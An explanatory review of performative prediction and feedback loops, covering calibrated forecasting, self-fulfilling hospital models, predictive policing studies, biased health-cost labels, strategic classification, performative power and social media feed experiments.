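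Perdomo (2025) proved in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that an algorithm can always find *calibrated* forecasts efficiently when predictions affect outcomes but not features. A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, the events it gives a 30% chance happen 30% of the time. The result holds even with sharp cutoffs, such as when a school gives extra help to every student whose predicted chance of success is below some level. The forecaster sometimes has to choose at random between several predictions.

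Perdomo also proved that calibrated forecasts can be about as inaccurate as possible. In his example, an event's probability is $p + 0.01$ if the forecast $p$ is at most 0.5, and $p - 0.01$ otherwise. A forecaster who chooses at random between 0.5 and a slightly higher number is almost perfectly calibrated, but their average squared error is about 0.25, which is no better than guessing. Forecasting 0 would reduce the error to 0.01, because the event would then happen 1% of the time.

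Retraining would make this forecaster worse. If the operator started the forecast at 0 and replaced it each round with the rate just observed, the forecast would rise by one percentage point a round until it reached the middle of the range, and the error would grow from 0.01 to about 0.25. The operator would see each new model fit the latest data better than the one before.

Even the optimal forecast may be bad for the people it is about. In this example, a forecast of 1 also has an error of 0.01, because the event then happens 99% of the time. If the event is defaulting on a loan, the forecast of 1 leads almost everyone to default, while the other forecast leads almost everyone to repay. A lender who compares the two only on accuracy has no reason to prefer either.

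### Predictions that fulfil or negate themselves

Fybish and Susnjak illustrate self-fulfilling and self-negating predictions with two hospital models. The self-fulfilling model predicts which patients will die, and doctors may withdraw life-saving treatment from those at high risk. The self-negating model predicts which patients will return soon after discharge, and staff give extra follow-up care to those at high risk.

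The mortality model can cause deaths that make it look accurate. If it wrongly predicts that a patient will die, doctors may withdraw treatment. If the patient then dies, the hospital records a correct prediction. Retraining on this record makes the model overestimate the risk for similar patients.

The readmission model can look inaccurate because its predictions lead to care that prevents readmissions. Suppose 40% of a group of patients would return without follow-up care and 10% would return with it, and the hospital gives the care to anyone with a predicted risk above 25%. The first model predicts 40%, so the patients get the care and only 10% return. The hospital retrains on that result, and the new model predicts 10%. The next patients get no follow-up care, and 40% of them return. If the hospital trains each model only on the latest patients, it will keep alternating between giving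 this group follow-up care and not giving it.

The hospital could avoid this by predicting what would happen *without* the extra care. It could learn this by withholding the care from a random group of patients, but Fybish and Susnjak point out that doing so raises serious ethical problems.

Predicting outcomes more accurately doesn't solve the problem either. Fybish and Susnjak describe a case in which doctors use predicted survival to decide who gets aggressive cancer treatment. The doctors prioritise patients with slow-growing tumours because their predicted survival is better, so patients with fast-growing tumours become less likely to survive. The example comes from *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023), in which van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues say developers should test whether using a model improves patients' health as well as whether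 its predictions are correct.

### Strength and impact

Fybish and Susnjak also propose a matrix to help operators decide how to manage these effects. *Performative strength* is how much deploying a model changes the data it later trains on or is tested on. *Performative impact* is how much good or harm results from that change. Each can be low, medium or high, and Fybish and Susnjak give an example for every combination:

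| Strength | Low impact | Medium impact | High impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Earthquake aftershock forecasts | Shop stock forecasts | A model used once to exploit a market |
| Medium | Personal music recommendations | Online shop recommendations | Bail decisions |
| High | Computer game characters | Surge pricing for taxis | Credit scoring |

Impact here includes only the benefit or harm that comes from the model changing its own data. A hurricane forecast can save many lives, but it has almost no performative impact because it doesn't change the hurricane.

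Fybish and Susnjak recommend ordinary monitoring if the loop's strength is low and its impact is low or medium. If strength is higher but impact is low, operators can safely use automatic retraining or algorithms that look for an optimal model. If impact is high, they advise operators to redesign the system around its real goal and not to rely on automatic retraining, however weak the loop is.

The matrix is useful mainly because it separates how strong a loop is from how harmful it is. A game character can respond to everything a player does without hurting anyone, while a bail model has severe effects even though a judge makes the final decision. The levels are subjective, as Fybish and Susnjak admit, and some of their placements are doubtful. They give shop stock forecasts medium impact because bad forecasts lead to spoiled food and lost sales. But those losses come from the forecast being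 wrong, not from the forecast changing demand, so by the hurricane rule they shouldn't count.

Predictive policing isn't in the matrix. Its impact would presumably be high, since it affects whom the police stop and arrest. The strength of its feedback loop is harder to judge, because it depends on how much of the data comes from patrols and on how police use the predictions.

### Two police districts

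The most common kind of predictive policing uses past crime records to decide where to send patrols. Police hear about some of these crimes from residents and discover others on patrol. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models the discovered crimes as coloured balls in an urn. Each ball stands for one recorded crime, and its colour shows the district. Every day the police draw a ball at random, send their one officer to that district and put the ball back, so each district's chance of a visit equals its share of the records. If the officer discovers a crime, the police add another ball of the same colour.

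Suppose districts A and B have equal crime, but A starts with 6 records and B with 4. When the officer next discovers a crime, there is a 60% chance that it is in A, which would raise A's share of the records to 7/11, and a 40% chance that it is in B, which would lower A's share to 6/11. A's expected share is then:

$$0.6 \times \tfrac{7}{11} + 0.4 \times \tfrac{6}{11} = 0.6$$

On average, the original error stays the same size. The police never learn that the districts are equal, because district A keeps getting 60% of the patrols and so produces 60% of the new records.

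Individual cities can end up far from this average. Ensign and colleagues use a known result about urns to show that A's share eventually settles at a random value drawn from a beta distribution, here $\mathrm{Beta}(6,4)$, which has a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of about 0.15. In about a quarter of cities, B would end up with most of the patrols despite starting with fewer records. If the districts had started with 600 and 400 records instead, A's share would stay close to 60% in almost every city.

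The error grows quickly if the police send *every* patrol to the district with more records. After ten discoveries, district A has 16 of the 20 records, or 80%. After 90, it has 96 of 100. The only change from before is the rule for turning records into patrols; the two districts still have equal crime, and the starting data is the same.

Ensign and colleagues prove that if the districts have different crime rates, even proportional patrols eventually all go to the district with more crime. This happens even if an officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to one district and 11% of visits to the other.

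This proof doesn't show how long the runaway takes, and it can take a very long time if the urn keeps every record. If both districts start with 10 records and the records grow at their expected rates, the second district doesn't reach 90% of the total until there are more than 300 billion records. But if police use only the records from the previous round, the ratio between the districts grows by 10% each round, and the second district reaches 90% after about 23 rounds. Old records slow the loop down, so a system that discards them reacts much faster to its own output.

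Ensign and colleagues therefore also simulated an urn that loses about 1% of its balls each day. They used figures for the two parts of Oakland, California, with the most recorded drug crime. Estimated drug use suggested that one area should get 56.7% of the patrols, but the simulation ended up sending every patrol there.

### What residents' reports change

Residents' reports weaken the loop, because people can call the police from a district that has no patrols. Ensign and colleagues find that giving reports and discoveries equal weight still leads to the wrong answer in Oakland, but their formula puts the first area's share at about 60%, only three percentage points too high. So reports that reflect real crime turn a runaway loop into one that settles near the right answer.

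Crimes reported to the police may not be representative of all crime. *Human in the Loop* (Isaac, 2018) describes an American survey in which victims had reported only 40% of nonlethal violent crimes and 32% of property crimes to the police. Non-white victims and men were less likely to report. Reporting can also depend on policing. Isaac cites a study of 26 large cities in which a 10% increase in police officers per resident was associated with a 1.5% increase in the reporting rate for household thefts. Another study estimated that people across Milwaukee made about 22,200 fewer emergency calls after the press reported that police officers had beaten Frank Jude. Black neighbourhoods accounted for more than half of the drop.

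Ensign and colleagues propose a simple correction for discovered crimes, in which police discard more of the records from places that get more patrols. In the example with 6 and 4 records, police would discard 60% of new records from A and 40% from B. A then contributes $0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.24$ of the discoveries and B contributes $0.4 \times 0.6 = 0.24$, so the records gradually become equal. Police could also keep all the records and give less weight to those from heavily patrolled places.

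The correction worked in their simulations, including one that used the published algorithm of PredPol, a company that sold predictive policing software. They ran that simulation 300 times, each covering a year, and trained the algorithm each day on the previous 180 days of data. The share of patrols varied wildly between runs without the correction, while with it the share was still quite noisy but varied around the correct value. The correction depends on officers discovering crime in proportion to how much there is. If officers in one district record offences that officers elsewhere ignore, discarding records at these rates won't remove the bias.

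The urn model also leaves out the possibility that patrols deter crime.

### The Oakland simulation

The best-known study of this loop is by Kristian Lum and William Isaac, who published it in 2016. They tested PredPol's algorithm on Oakland's records of drug crime. The algorithm treats crimes like earthquakes, which make aftershocks nearby more likely. It divides a city into squares and calculates the expected crime rate in square $r$ at time $t$:

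$$\lambda_r(t) = \mu_r + \sum_{t_i < t} a\,\omega\, e^{-\omega(t-t_i)}$$

Here $\mu_r$ is the square's usual rate, and each earlier crime, at time $t_i$, adds to it. $a$ sets how much each crime adds, and $\omega$ sets how quickly that addition fades. The formula includes no information about race, and according to The Markup (2021), PredPol has said that this eliminates the possibility of the civil rights violations seen with other systems.

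To estimate drug crime without relying on police data, Lum and Isaac combined a national health survey on drug use with a synthetic population, a simulated set of residents that matches census data. Their estimate suggested that drug use was spread widely across Oakland. But the police records were concentrated in a few areas, with about 200 times as many drug arrests in West Oakland and around International Boulevard as elsewhere, according to Oakland North's *Critics say a predictive policing system could amplify racial bias in Oakland*.

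The algorithm chose places that matched the police records, not the health survey. Isaac reports that it would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, and people of other races at about 1.5 times the white rate. This result doesn't depend on a feedback loop, because the records were already biased and the algorithm would have chosen these places on its first day of use.

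Lum and Isaac then added a feedback loop by assuming that patrols would find 20% more crime in the targeted squares. The algorithm's predictions increasingly placed most crime in those squares. Lum's summary for the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias*, calls this a "vicious cycle". But the size of the effect depends on the 20% figure, which Lum and Isaac chose rather than measured.

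Critics objected that people don't always use drugs at home, so a survey of where users live is a poor guide to where drug crime happens. In HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum replies that most drug use happens indoors, often in private homes, and that about 65% of the recorded incidents were for possession rather than selling. She adds that the feedback result doesn't depend on the survey, because extra records from targeted places would make any dataset less representative, even one that started out accurate.

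Another objection was that PredPol didn't predict drug crime. Lum says the study used drug crime because health surveys provided a comparison, and that the argument applies to other crimes too. That seems right for crimes that police discover mainly on patrol. It is less convincing for burglary. Most burglary records begin with a call from the victim, so the urn model would predict a weaker loop.

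### Trials, audits and current use

Oakland's police never used these predictions, so nobody could observe how officers would have used them. Better evidence exists for one part of the loop, that police records follow police strategy. Isaac writes that New York's police began to focus on minor offences in the 1990s. Arrests for having marijuana in public rose from 1,851 in 1994 to 39,212 in 2003, and enforcement moved from transit and tourist areas towards public housing. No algorithm was involved, but a model trained on these records would have estimated a huge increase in drug crime around public housing.

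In 2015, George Mohler and colleagues published two randomised field trials, one in Los Angeles and one in Kent, England, that tested whether predictions help police reduce crime. The algorithm predicted 1.4 to 2.2 times as much crime as human analysts did. Patrols that followed its predictions reduced crime by an average of 7.4%, while patrols that followed the analysts' predictions had no significant effect. Mohler co-founded PredPol, so he had a financial interest in the result.

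In the Los Angeles trial, the racial make-up of arrests didn't differ significantly between days when officers followed the algorithm and days when they followed the analysts. This is evidence that the algorithm didn't make arrests more biased than existing practice. But the algorithm and the analysts could still have been biased, because both relied on police data. The trial was also a poor test for runaway feedback, because it focused on burglary and car crime, which police mostly learn about from victims.

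The Markup notes that independent audits are rare, partly because companies haven't released their raw data. In 2023 it compared 23,631 predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey, with crimes later reported there. Fewer than 100 predictions matched, a success rate below 0.5%. Police hadn't patrolled any of the predicted places at the predicted times, so patrols can't have made the predictions false by preventing crimes. But each prediction covered a small area and a short time, so the low success rate doesn't show that the software did worse than an analyst would have. None of these trials and audits followed the whole loop, from predictions to patrols to new records to changed predictions.

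Many police departments have tried predictive policing, and some have abandoned it. Motherboard's *Minority retort why Oakland police turned down predictive policing* cites a 2014 survey in which 38% of the American police departments surveyed said they already used it and 70% expected to introduce it within two to five years. Oakland decided against it, and nearby Richmond and Milpitas ended their contracts with PredPol. Some officials doubted that knowing where a crime might happen would help them prevent it. Los Angeles stopped using PredPol in 2020, and the company, by then called Geolitica, closed at the end of 2023. Other companies still sell similar software, and Amnesty International reported in 2025 that 32 British police forces had used systems that predict where crime will happen.

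## How can one tell whose interests a system serves?

To find out whose interests a system serves, we can list everyone it affects, identify the number its operator optimises, and ask who gains and who loses when that number rises. We can't tell who benefits from a feedback loop just by knowing that it is strong or stable.

The list should cover at least six roles: the operator, users, subjects, *payers* (who fund the system), *suppliers* (who provide the content it sorts) and *outsiders* (who have no dealings with the system but are affected by it). One person can have several roles. The number should be the metric that engineers use to train and choose models, which may differ from the goal in the company's mission statement.

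For a spam filter, a lender's credit model and an advertising-funded feed, the results might look like this:

| Party | Spam filter | Lender's credit model | Advertising-funded feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number that rises | Messages sorted correctly | Profit on loans | Viewing time |
| Operator | Gains, because people keep using its email | Gains | Gains, because it can show more advertisements |
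| Users | Gain | Loan officers: little change | Gain if the extra time is worth it to them |
| Subjects | Honest senders gain, spammers lose | Applicants gain if the bank finds more people who will repay, and lose if it just charges more | The same people as the users |
| Payers | Advertisers and business customers gain if more people use the service | Borrowers, who are also subjects | Advertisers gain if viewers notice the advertisements |
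| Suppliers | The same people as the subjects | None | Gain if their posts hold attention, lose if other posts replace them |
| Outsiders | Gain if spam becomes less profitable | Borrowers' families gain or lose with the borrowers | Depends on what the posts lead people to do |

These entries come from reasoning about incentives, so evidence could overturn them. A better spam filter hurts spammers, but few people would want the filter to serve spammers, so a good system doesn't have to benefit everyone. The feed's effect on its users is the hardest entry to fill in from viewing time alone.

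The lender's column is mixed because an accurate model doesn't remove the conflict between a bank and its applicants. *Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) uses a simple example in which a firm gains a fixed amount from accepting a good applicant, loses the same amount from accepting a bad one, and gets nothing from a rejection. A bank with these payoffs would lend to anyone more likely than not to repay. But a default usually costs a bank far more than a repaid loan earns. Suppose a repaid loan earns $1,000 and a default costs $9,000. If the bank lends to ten people who each have an 80% chance of repaying, it can expect to earn $8,000 and lose $18,000. It therefore rejects all ten, although about eight of them would have repaid. A better model that could identify those eight would help both them and the bank.

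### Three causes of bad outcomes

A system can harm someone for quite different reasons, though people often call all such systems "misaligned". With a *wrong proxy*, the operator measures the wrong thing, which often harms the operator too. With a *conflict of interest*, the operator gains from what harms the other party. With *strategic behaviour*, subjects change the system's inputs, and a measure that used to work stops working.

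One way to tell these cases apart is to imagine offering the operator a free, perfect measure of what its users or subjects need. An operator using a wrong proxy would accept it, while one with a conflict of interest would have a reason to refuse. An operator whose subjects game the system would also accept it, but the new measure would help only if subjects couldn't manipulate it.

### A wrong proxy in hospitals

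The hospital screening tool from the O'Reilly essay is the best-documented case of a wrong proxy. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines the tool, which American health systems use to choose patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply tools of this type to about 200 million people a year. Outside researchers rarely see how a commercial tool works, but this team had the inputs, the predictions and the quantity the tool was trained to predict.

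The data covered 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The tool gave each patient a risk score. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

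The bias came from the tool's *label* (the quantity a model learns to predict), which was the patient's total medical costs in the coming year. The tool didn't use race as an input. It predicted costs about equally well for both groups. In the top 5% of scores, for example, costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. But care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so a tool that predicts costs accurately will underestimate how ill Black patients are. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the lower costs, including difficulty getting to appointments, lower trust in the health system and differences in how doctors treat Black patients.

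To measure the effect on admissions to the programme, the team simulated replacing healthier white patients just above the cutoff with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients being swapped were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the automatically identified group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The team also trained three new models in the same way on different labels. For each, they looked at the patients with the top 3% of scores:

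| Label | Share of all patients' costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs, from emergencies and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The choice of label nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the group. An engineer comparing the three models' overall accuracy might have thought the choice hardly mattered, because all three predicted all three outcomes reasonably well.

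Doctors made the final decisions about enrolment and corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. If the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores, 18.3% would have been Black. Choosing the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions would have raised the share of Black patients to 29.2%.

Total cost was a doubtful target even for a hospital that cared only about its budget, because programmes like this one save money mainly by preventing emergencies, and they *increase* spending on primary care and help at home. This weakens the objection that there was a conflict of interest because the programme was partly meant to save money.

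The manufacturer's response also suggests that the problem was a wrong proxy. The company repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. It then worked with Obermeyer and colleagues on a new label that combined health with cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. This was a test on existing data, and the team still hoped to add the improvements to a later version of the product.

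### Is it the same loop as in policing?

In their O'Reilly essay, Bowne-Anderson and Loukides saw the same kind of feedback loop in the hospital tool as in predictive policing, and summed up the hospital's case as "If you spend more, you get more care." The study doesn't support this. Patrols determine which crimes the police discover, but patients whom the hospital tool passes over still see doctors and get bills, so the hospital keeps collecting the data it needs on them.

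A weaker loop could exist. Joining the programme might raise a patient's score the next year by increasing spending on primary care, or lower it by preventing a hospital stay. Obermeyer and colleagues didn't follow the tool through retraining, so they can't say which effect is larger. But the programme enrolled only 1.3% of the sample, and their checks ruled out a large effect on the health measures they used. Changing the label removed most of the bias without interrupting any loop.

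Black patients in the sample had higher average costs than white patients, $8,442 compared with $7,540, because they were sicker. They cost less only than white patients who were equally ill, so the essay's explanation that white patients spend more also needs correcting.

### A conflict of interest in search

In 1998, Google was a research project at Stanford University, and most commercial search engines made their money from advertising. *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine* (Brin and Page, 1998), the paper that introduced Google, included an appendix on the "mixed motives" that advertising created. Brin and Page expected advertising-funded search engines to be "inherently biased towards the advertisers and away from the needs of the consumers".

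In one of their examples, a search for "cellular phone" on their prototype returned a study of how phones distract drivers as a top result, because the ranking method gave the study a high importance score. A search company that sold advertisements to phone companies would have found that result hard to justify to them.

They also noticed that a major search engine didn't return a large airline's home page when someone searched for the airline by name. The airline had bought an expensive advertisement linked to that search. A better search engine would have made the advertisement unnecessary and might have lost the revenue from it.

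The airline's home page is obviously a good answer, so a better measure of relevance would not have solved this problem. If the search engine left the page out to protect its revenue, this was a conflict of interest. But Brin and Page didn't show that the omission was deliberate, and a technical fault could have had the same result. Their appendix is an argument about incentives with a few anecdotes, and they had a rival search engine to promote.

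The conflict is also only partial. Brin and Page argued that better search leaves consumers needing fewer advertisements, but they accepted that companies would always pay for advertisements to win customers from competitors or announce something new. They worried most about bias that nobody could detect, such as a search engine slightly raising the results of friendly companies and lowering those of competitors. They concluded that the world needed a competitive search engine that was transparent and academic, though Google later became an advertising company.

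### Why clicks may not show what people want

Even an operator with no conflict of interest can serve users badly if it assumes that they want whatever they click on. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare such an operator to a party host whose guest eats a whole bowl of potato chips. The host kindly refills the bowl, but the guest was hoping the host would take it away. If the bowl had contained salad, the guest might have been glad of more, but the host would have seen the same empty bowl.

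In their model, a user has an impulsive side, "system 1", and a forward-looking side, "system 2". The user views items one at a time. Each item has a probability $p$ of appealing to system 1, in which case the user automatically goes on to the next one. Otherwise system 2 decides whether to stay. After each item, system 2 has a probability $q$ of still being interested. While it is interested, items are worth $v$ on average. Every item also costs $W$, the value of what the user could be doing instead. The expected number of items viewed, $T$, and the expected net value to system 2, $S$, are:

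$$T = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p} \qquad\qquad S = \frac{v-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

The first term in each formula covers the part of the visit that the user wants. The second covers the time they spend scrolling after they have had enough. If $S$ would be negative, the user stays away and both quantities are zero.

With $v = 2$ and $W = 1$, several versions of a feed compare like this:

| Feed | $q$ | $p$ | Items per visit | Net value to the user |
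|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| More interesting | 8/9 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| More tempting | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| Even more tempting | 0.8 | 5/6 | 10 | 0 |
| Most tempting | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

An operator that measures only the length of visits can't tell whether a feed has become more interesting or more tempting. If the operator keeps making the feed more tempting, visits get longer until they are worth nothing to the user, who then suddenly quits.

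Tempting features can also be good for users. Kleinberg and colleagues consider feeds where more tempting items are also more valuable. If $v$ is $2 + 0.8p$ in this example, the user does best at $p = 0.5$, where a visit lasts 6 items and is worth 6. Visits can reach about 13.6 items before the user quits, but a visit that long is worth nothing to the user.

The operator in this model wants to make its users happy but uses the wrong proxy for their happiness. The operator of an advertising-funded feed may also have a conflict of interest. The model also assumes that system 2's preferences are the person's real ones. That seems reasonable for someone who keeps trying to delete an app, but less so for someone who planned to work and ended up enjoying an evening of videos.

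### When subjects change their behaviour

The standard model of strategic behaviour, from *Strategic Classification* (2015), is a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a rule for classifying people. Contestant sees the rule and can spend resources to change their features before Jury applies it. Jury therefore needs a rule that will work well after Contestant has made these changes. Spam filtering motivated one of the first models of this kind, according to *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020).

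A person with features $x$ changes them to:

$$x' = \arg\max_{x'} \big[\,h(x') - c(x,x')\,\big]$$

Here $h$ is 1 if the rule accepts the person and $-1$ if it rejects them, and $c$ is the cost of the change. A change that turns rejection into acceptance is worth 2, so people make it if $c$ is less than 2.

Suppose a bank would ideally lend to everyone with a credit score of at least 600. Applicants can pay to raise their scores without becoming more likely to repay, and they will buy up to 40 extra points to get a loan. If the bank sets its cutoff at 600, everyone who started at 560 or above gets a loan. A cutoff of 640 limits loans to exactly the people the bank wanted, but those who started between 600 and 639 have to pay for extra points to get loans they already deserved. Someone who started at 600 spends as much on points as the loan is worth to them.

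Hardt and colleagues prove this result for a simple model with one feature. The firm's best cutoff rises by exactly the amount that people are willing to spend. This protects the firm's accuracy, but good applicants bear the cost of meeting the higher cutoff.

### When users' effort helps both sides

People also change their behavior to help a model work. *Generalized Strategic Classification and the Case of Aligned Incentives* (Levanon and Rosenfeld, 2022) distinguishes predictions *about* users, as in lending and hiring, from predictions *for* users, as in search and recommendation. A shopper wants the system's prediction to be correct, whereas a loan applicant wants a positive one.

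They call a task *incentive-aligned* if the operator has some rule $h$ available such that, for every available rule $h'$:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}\{h(\Delta_h(x;z)) \neq y\}\big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}\{h'(x) \neq y\}\big]$$

Here $y$ is the correct answer, and $\Delta_h(x;z)$ is what users show the system after responding to $h$ using their private information, $z$. The left side is the error rate after users respond, and the right side is a rule's error rate if nobody responds. So a task is incentive-aligned if some rule makes no more mistakes with users' responses than the best rule makes without them.

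For example, suppose a shop has 100 customers, half of whom want warm coats and half light ones. The shop gives each customer a "warm" or "light" profile based on past purchases. It gets 80 profiles right, so if it follows them, it recommends the wrong coat to 20 customers. The shop then explains how its recommendations work and lets customers edit their profiles easily. Customers judge their own needs correctly 90% of the time, so the shop now recommends the wrong coat to only 10. It sells more coats, and more customers see coats they want.

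If customers were right only 70% of the time, the shop would make 30 mistakes. No other rule based on the edited profiles would do better, so the task would not be incentive-aligned.

Levanon and Rosenfeld also tested a training method that anticipates users' responses, using data on 290 shoppers who had each rated 40 coats. The method made better predictions than a standard one, even when shoppers relied on only four past experiences. But the researchers simulated how shoppers would respond, so the experiment doesn't show that real customers would put in the effort.

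Surprisingly, the definition is weak enough to include the bank example. With a cutoff of 640, the bank makes exactly as many mistakes as it would have made at 600 if nobody had responded, and the formula allows a tie. Levanon and Rosenfeld describe the condition in words as *better* performance after users respond, which would exclude the bank. Even with that stricter condition, the definition would count only the system's mistakes, not what users spend on responding. It also takes the correct answer $y$ as given. If a feed's engineers define $y$ as whether someone will click, the task could be incentive-aligned even if users regret most of their clicks.

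### How far an operator can steer people

A conflict of interest does more damage when the operator can change what people do. Hardt and colleagues call this ability *performative power* and define it as the largest average change that an operator could cause in a group:

$$P = \sup_{a \in A}\; \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}\big[d(z_i,\, z_i^{a})\big]$$

Here $n$ is the number of people in the group and $A$ is the set of actions open to the operator, such as deploying a different model. The data about person $i$ is currently $z_i$ and would be $z_i^{a}$ if the operator took action $a$, and $d$ measures the difference between the two. On a video platform, the group could be viewers, with data on how long they watch a certain genre, or video makers, with data describing their videos. A platform may have much more power over one group than the other.

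An operator can improve its predictions by learning what people do or by steering them towards behaviour that is easier to predict. Hardt and colleagues prove that an operator gains little from steering if it has little performative power $P$, meaning little ability to change people's behaviour. Training on existing data gives a loss at most $4LP$ higher than the best possible, where $L$ is the maximum rate at which the loss changes with the data.

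Competition reduces this power. In their model, a firm's power is limited by how much better its service is than people's other options. If two firms offer identical services and people freely choose the better deal, each firm's power falls to zero. Applicants at the bank would not pay for 40 extra points if another bank would lend to them at 600. Real services are rarely identical, so this result is best treated as a limiting case.

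*An engine not a camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024) measured performative power in online search. More than 80 people installed a browser extension that randomly rearranged some of their search results and collected data on about 57,000 searches over five months. Moving Google's top result down one place reduced clicks on it by 42%, and moving it down two places by more than half. When the extension combined a lower position with added advertisements or shopping boxes, clicks fell by 66%. The effect of position seemed even larger on Bing, but participants used Bing too rarely for a precise estimate.

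If people chose search results only by fixed preferences, the order would have made no difference. The experiment was inspired by a case in which the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion in 2017 for favouring its own shopping service. Google's real changes often moved competitors down by several places, so Mendler-Dünner and colleagues treat their figures as a lower bound on Google's power. However, the experiment had few participants, and other users might respond differently.

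Hardt and colleagues stress that power is also different from harm. A search engine can use its control over the top position to hide a competitor or to keep people away from a scam, and clicks on the affected site would fall by a similar amount in both cases.

### Parties with more than one interest

Giving each party a single entry in the payoff table assumes that its members all want the same thing. The spam filter's subjects don't, so honest senders and spammers need separate entries. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* extends the Jury and Contestant game to subjects who want different outcomes from the same classifier. In a hospital, one patient may want a high risk score to get more follow-up care, while another may want a low one to be left alone.

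A single person can also have conflicting interests, like the guest with the potato chips. If each interest gets its own entry, whoever fills in the table has to decide which one counts, and click data can't settle that. Operators can have conflicting goals too. The hospital wanted to reduce costs and to help its sickest patients, and the best label for one goal wasn't the best for the other.

Roles also overlap. The O'Reilly essay points out that everyone on Facebook or Twitter can both supply and consume content. When a feed promotes an angry argument, the person who started it may gain an audience but have a less pleasant time as a user.

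Dividing the parties further makes the table more accurate but harder to use, because with enough entries, every system helps someone and hurts someone else. It is reasonable to stop once everyone in an entry would gain or lose together from the same change in the operator's metric.

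## What have experiments on social media and video feeds found?

Viewing time alone doesn't show whether an advertising-funded feed serves its users. Since 2020, researchers have run several large experiments that change people's feeds or compare two versions of them. Most of this work is about American politics, and researchers often measure *affective polarisation*, which is how much people dislike supporters of the other party. Surveys usually measure it with a "feeling thermometer" that runs from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Researchers often report effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much people's answers vary, to compare effects across different questions.

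### What Twitter users said they wanted

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tested whether a feed built to maximise engagement shows people what they say they want. In February 2023 they recruited 806 Twitter users and collected, for each user, the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown and the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. The algorithm ranked tweets by predicting several kinds of engagement, such as replying, retweeting or lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. Participants read both sets in random order and, for each tweet, reported how it made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

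| Measure | Algorithm's tweets compared with newest tweets |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | 0.47 SD higher |
| Partisanship | 0.24 SD higher |
| Hostility towards the opposing political side | 0.24 SD higher |
| Anger felt by the reader | 0.27 SD higher |
| Happiness felt by the reader | 0.12 SD higher |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | 0.17 SD worse |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all topics | 0.06 SD higher |
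| Wanting to see such tweets, politics only | 0.18 SD lower |

Twitter's own tests had found that the algorithm increased the time people spent on the site, which benefited the company. Users slightly preferred the algorithm's selection overall, but for political tweets they preferred the newest ones. Engagement therefore conflicted with what users said they wanted mostly on politics, much as the conflict in Google Search varied with the query.

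Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the ten tweets each person most wanted to see out of roughly twenty. It was less angry and less partisan, but nearly all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other side, and nearly all of the drop in hostility from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. A feed based on stated preferences could therefore serve its readers while doing little to reduce attacks on people they dislike.

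When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility, the feed contained much less hostility and didn't become more one-sided. This might work even better on a real platform, which would have far more than twenty tweets to choose from. The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and they had to consider every tweet, including ones they would normally have scrolled past.

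### Facebook and Instagram in the 2020 election

Academics and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, jointly ran experiments around the 2020 US presidential election. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports one in which randomly chosen users got a newest-first feed for three months. These users spent much less time on the platforms. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that on Facebook, the share of content from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds and the share of uncivil content fell by almost half. The newest-first feed had no detectable effect on affective polarisation.

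A second experiment, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023), tested the echo chamber idea by showing some of its 23,377 Facebook users less content from friends, pages and groups that shared their politics. These sources supplied 36.2% of what the treated users saw, compared with 53.7% in the control group. None of eight measures of political attitudes changed detectably. The treated users were more likely to engage with each like-minded post they saw, which partly offset the reduction.

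Nyhan and colleagues also looked at ordinary Facebook feeds. The median user got about half of their content from like-minded sources, and only about a fifth of users got more than three quarters of their content from such sources. Political content made up about 7% of what the median user saw.

Critics dispute how much these results show. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues point out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (2024) that Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's feed during the experiment to limit misinformation about voter fraud. The control group therefore didn't have Facebook's usual algorithm. Using another dataset from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues estimate that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% in the months after the election.

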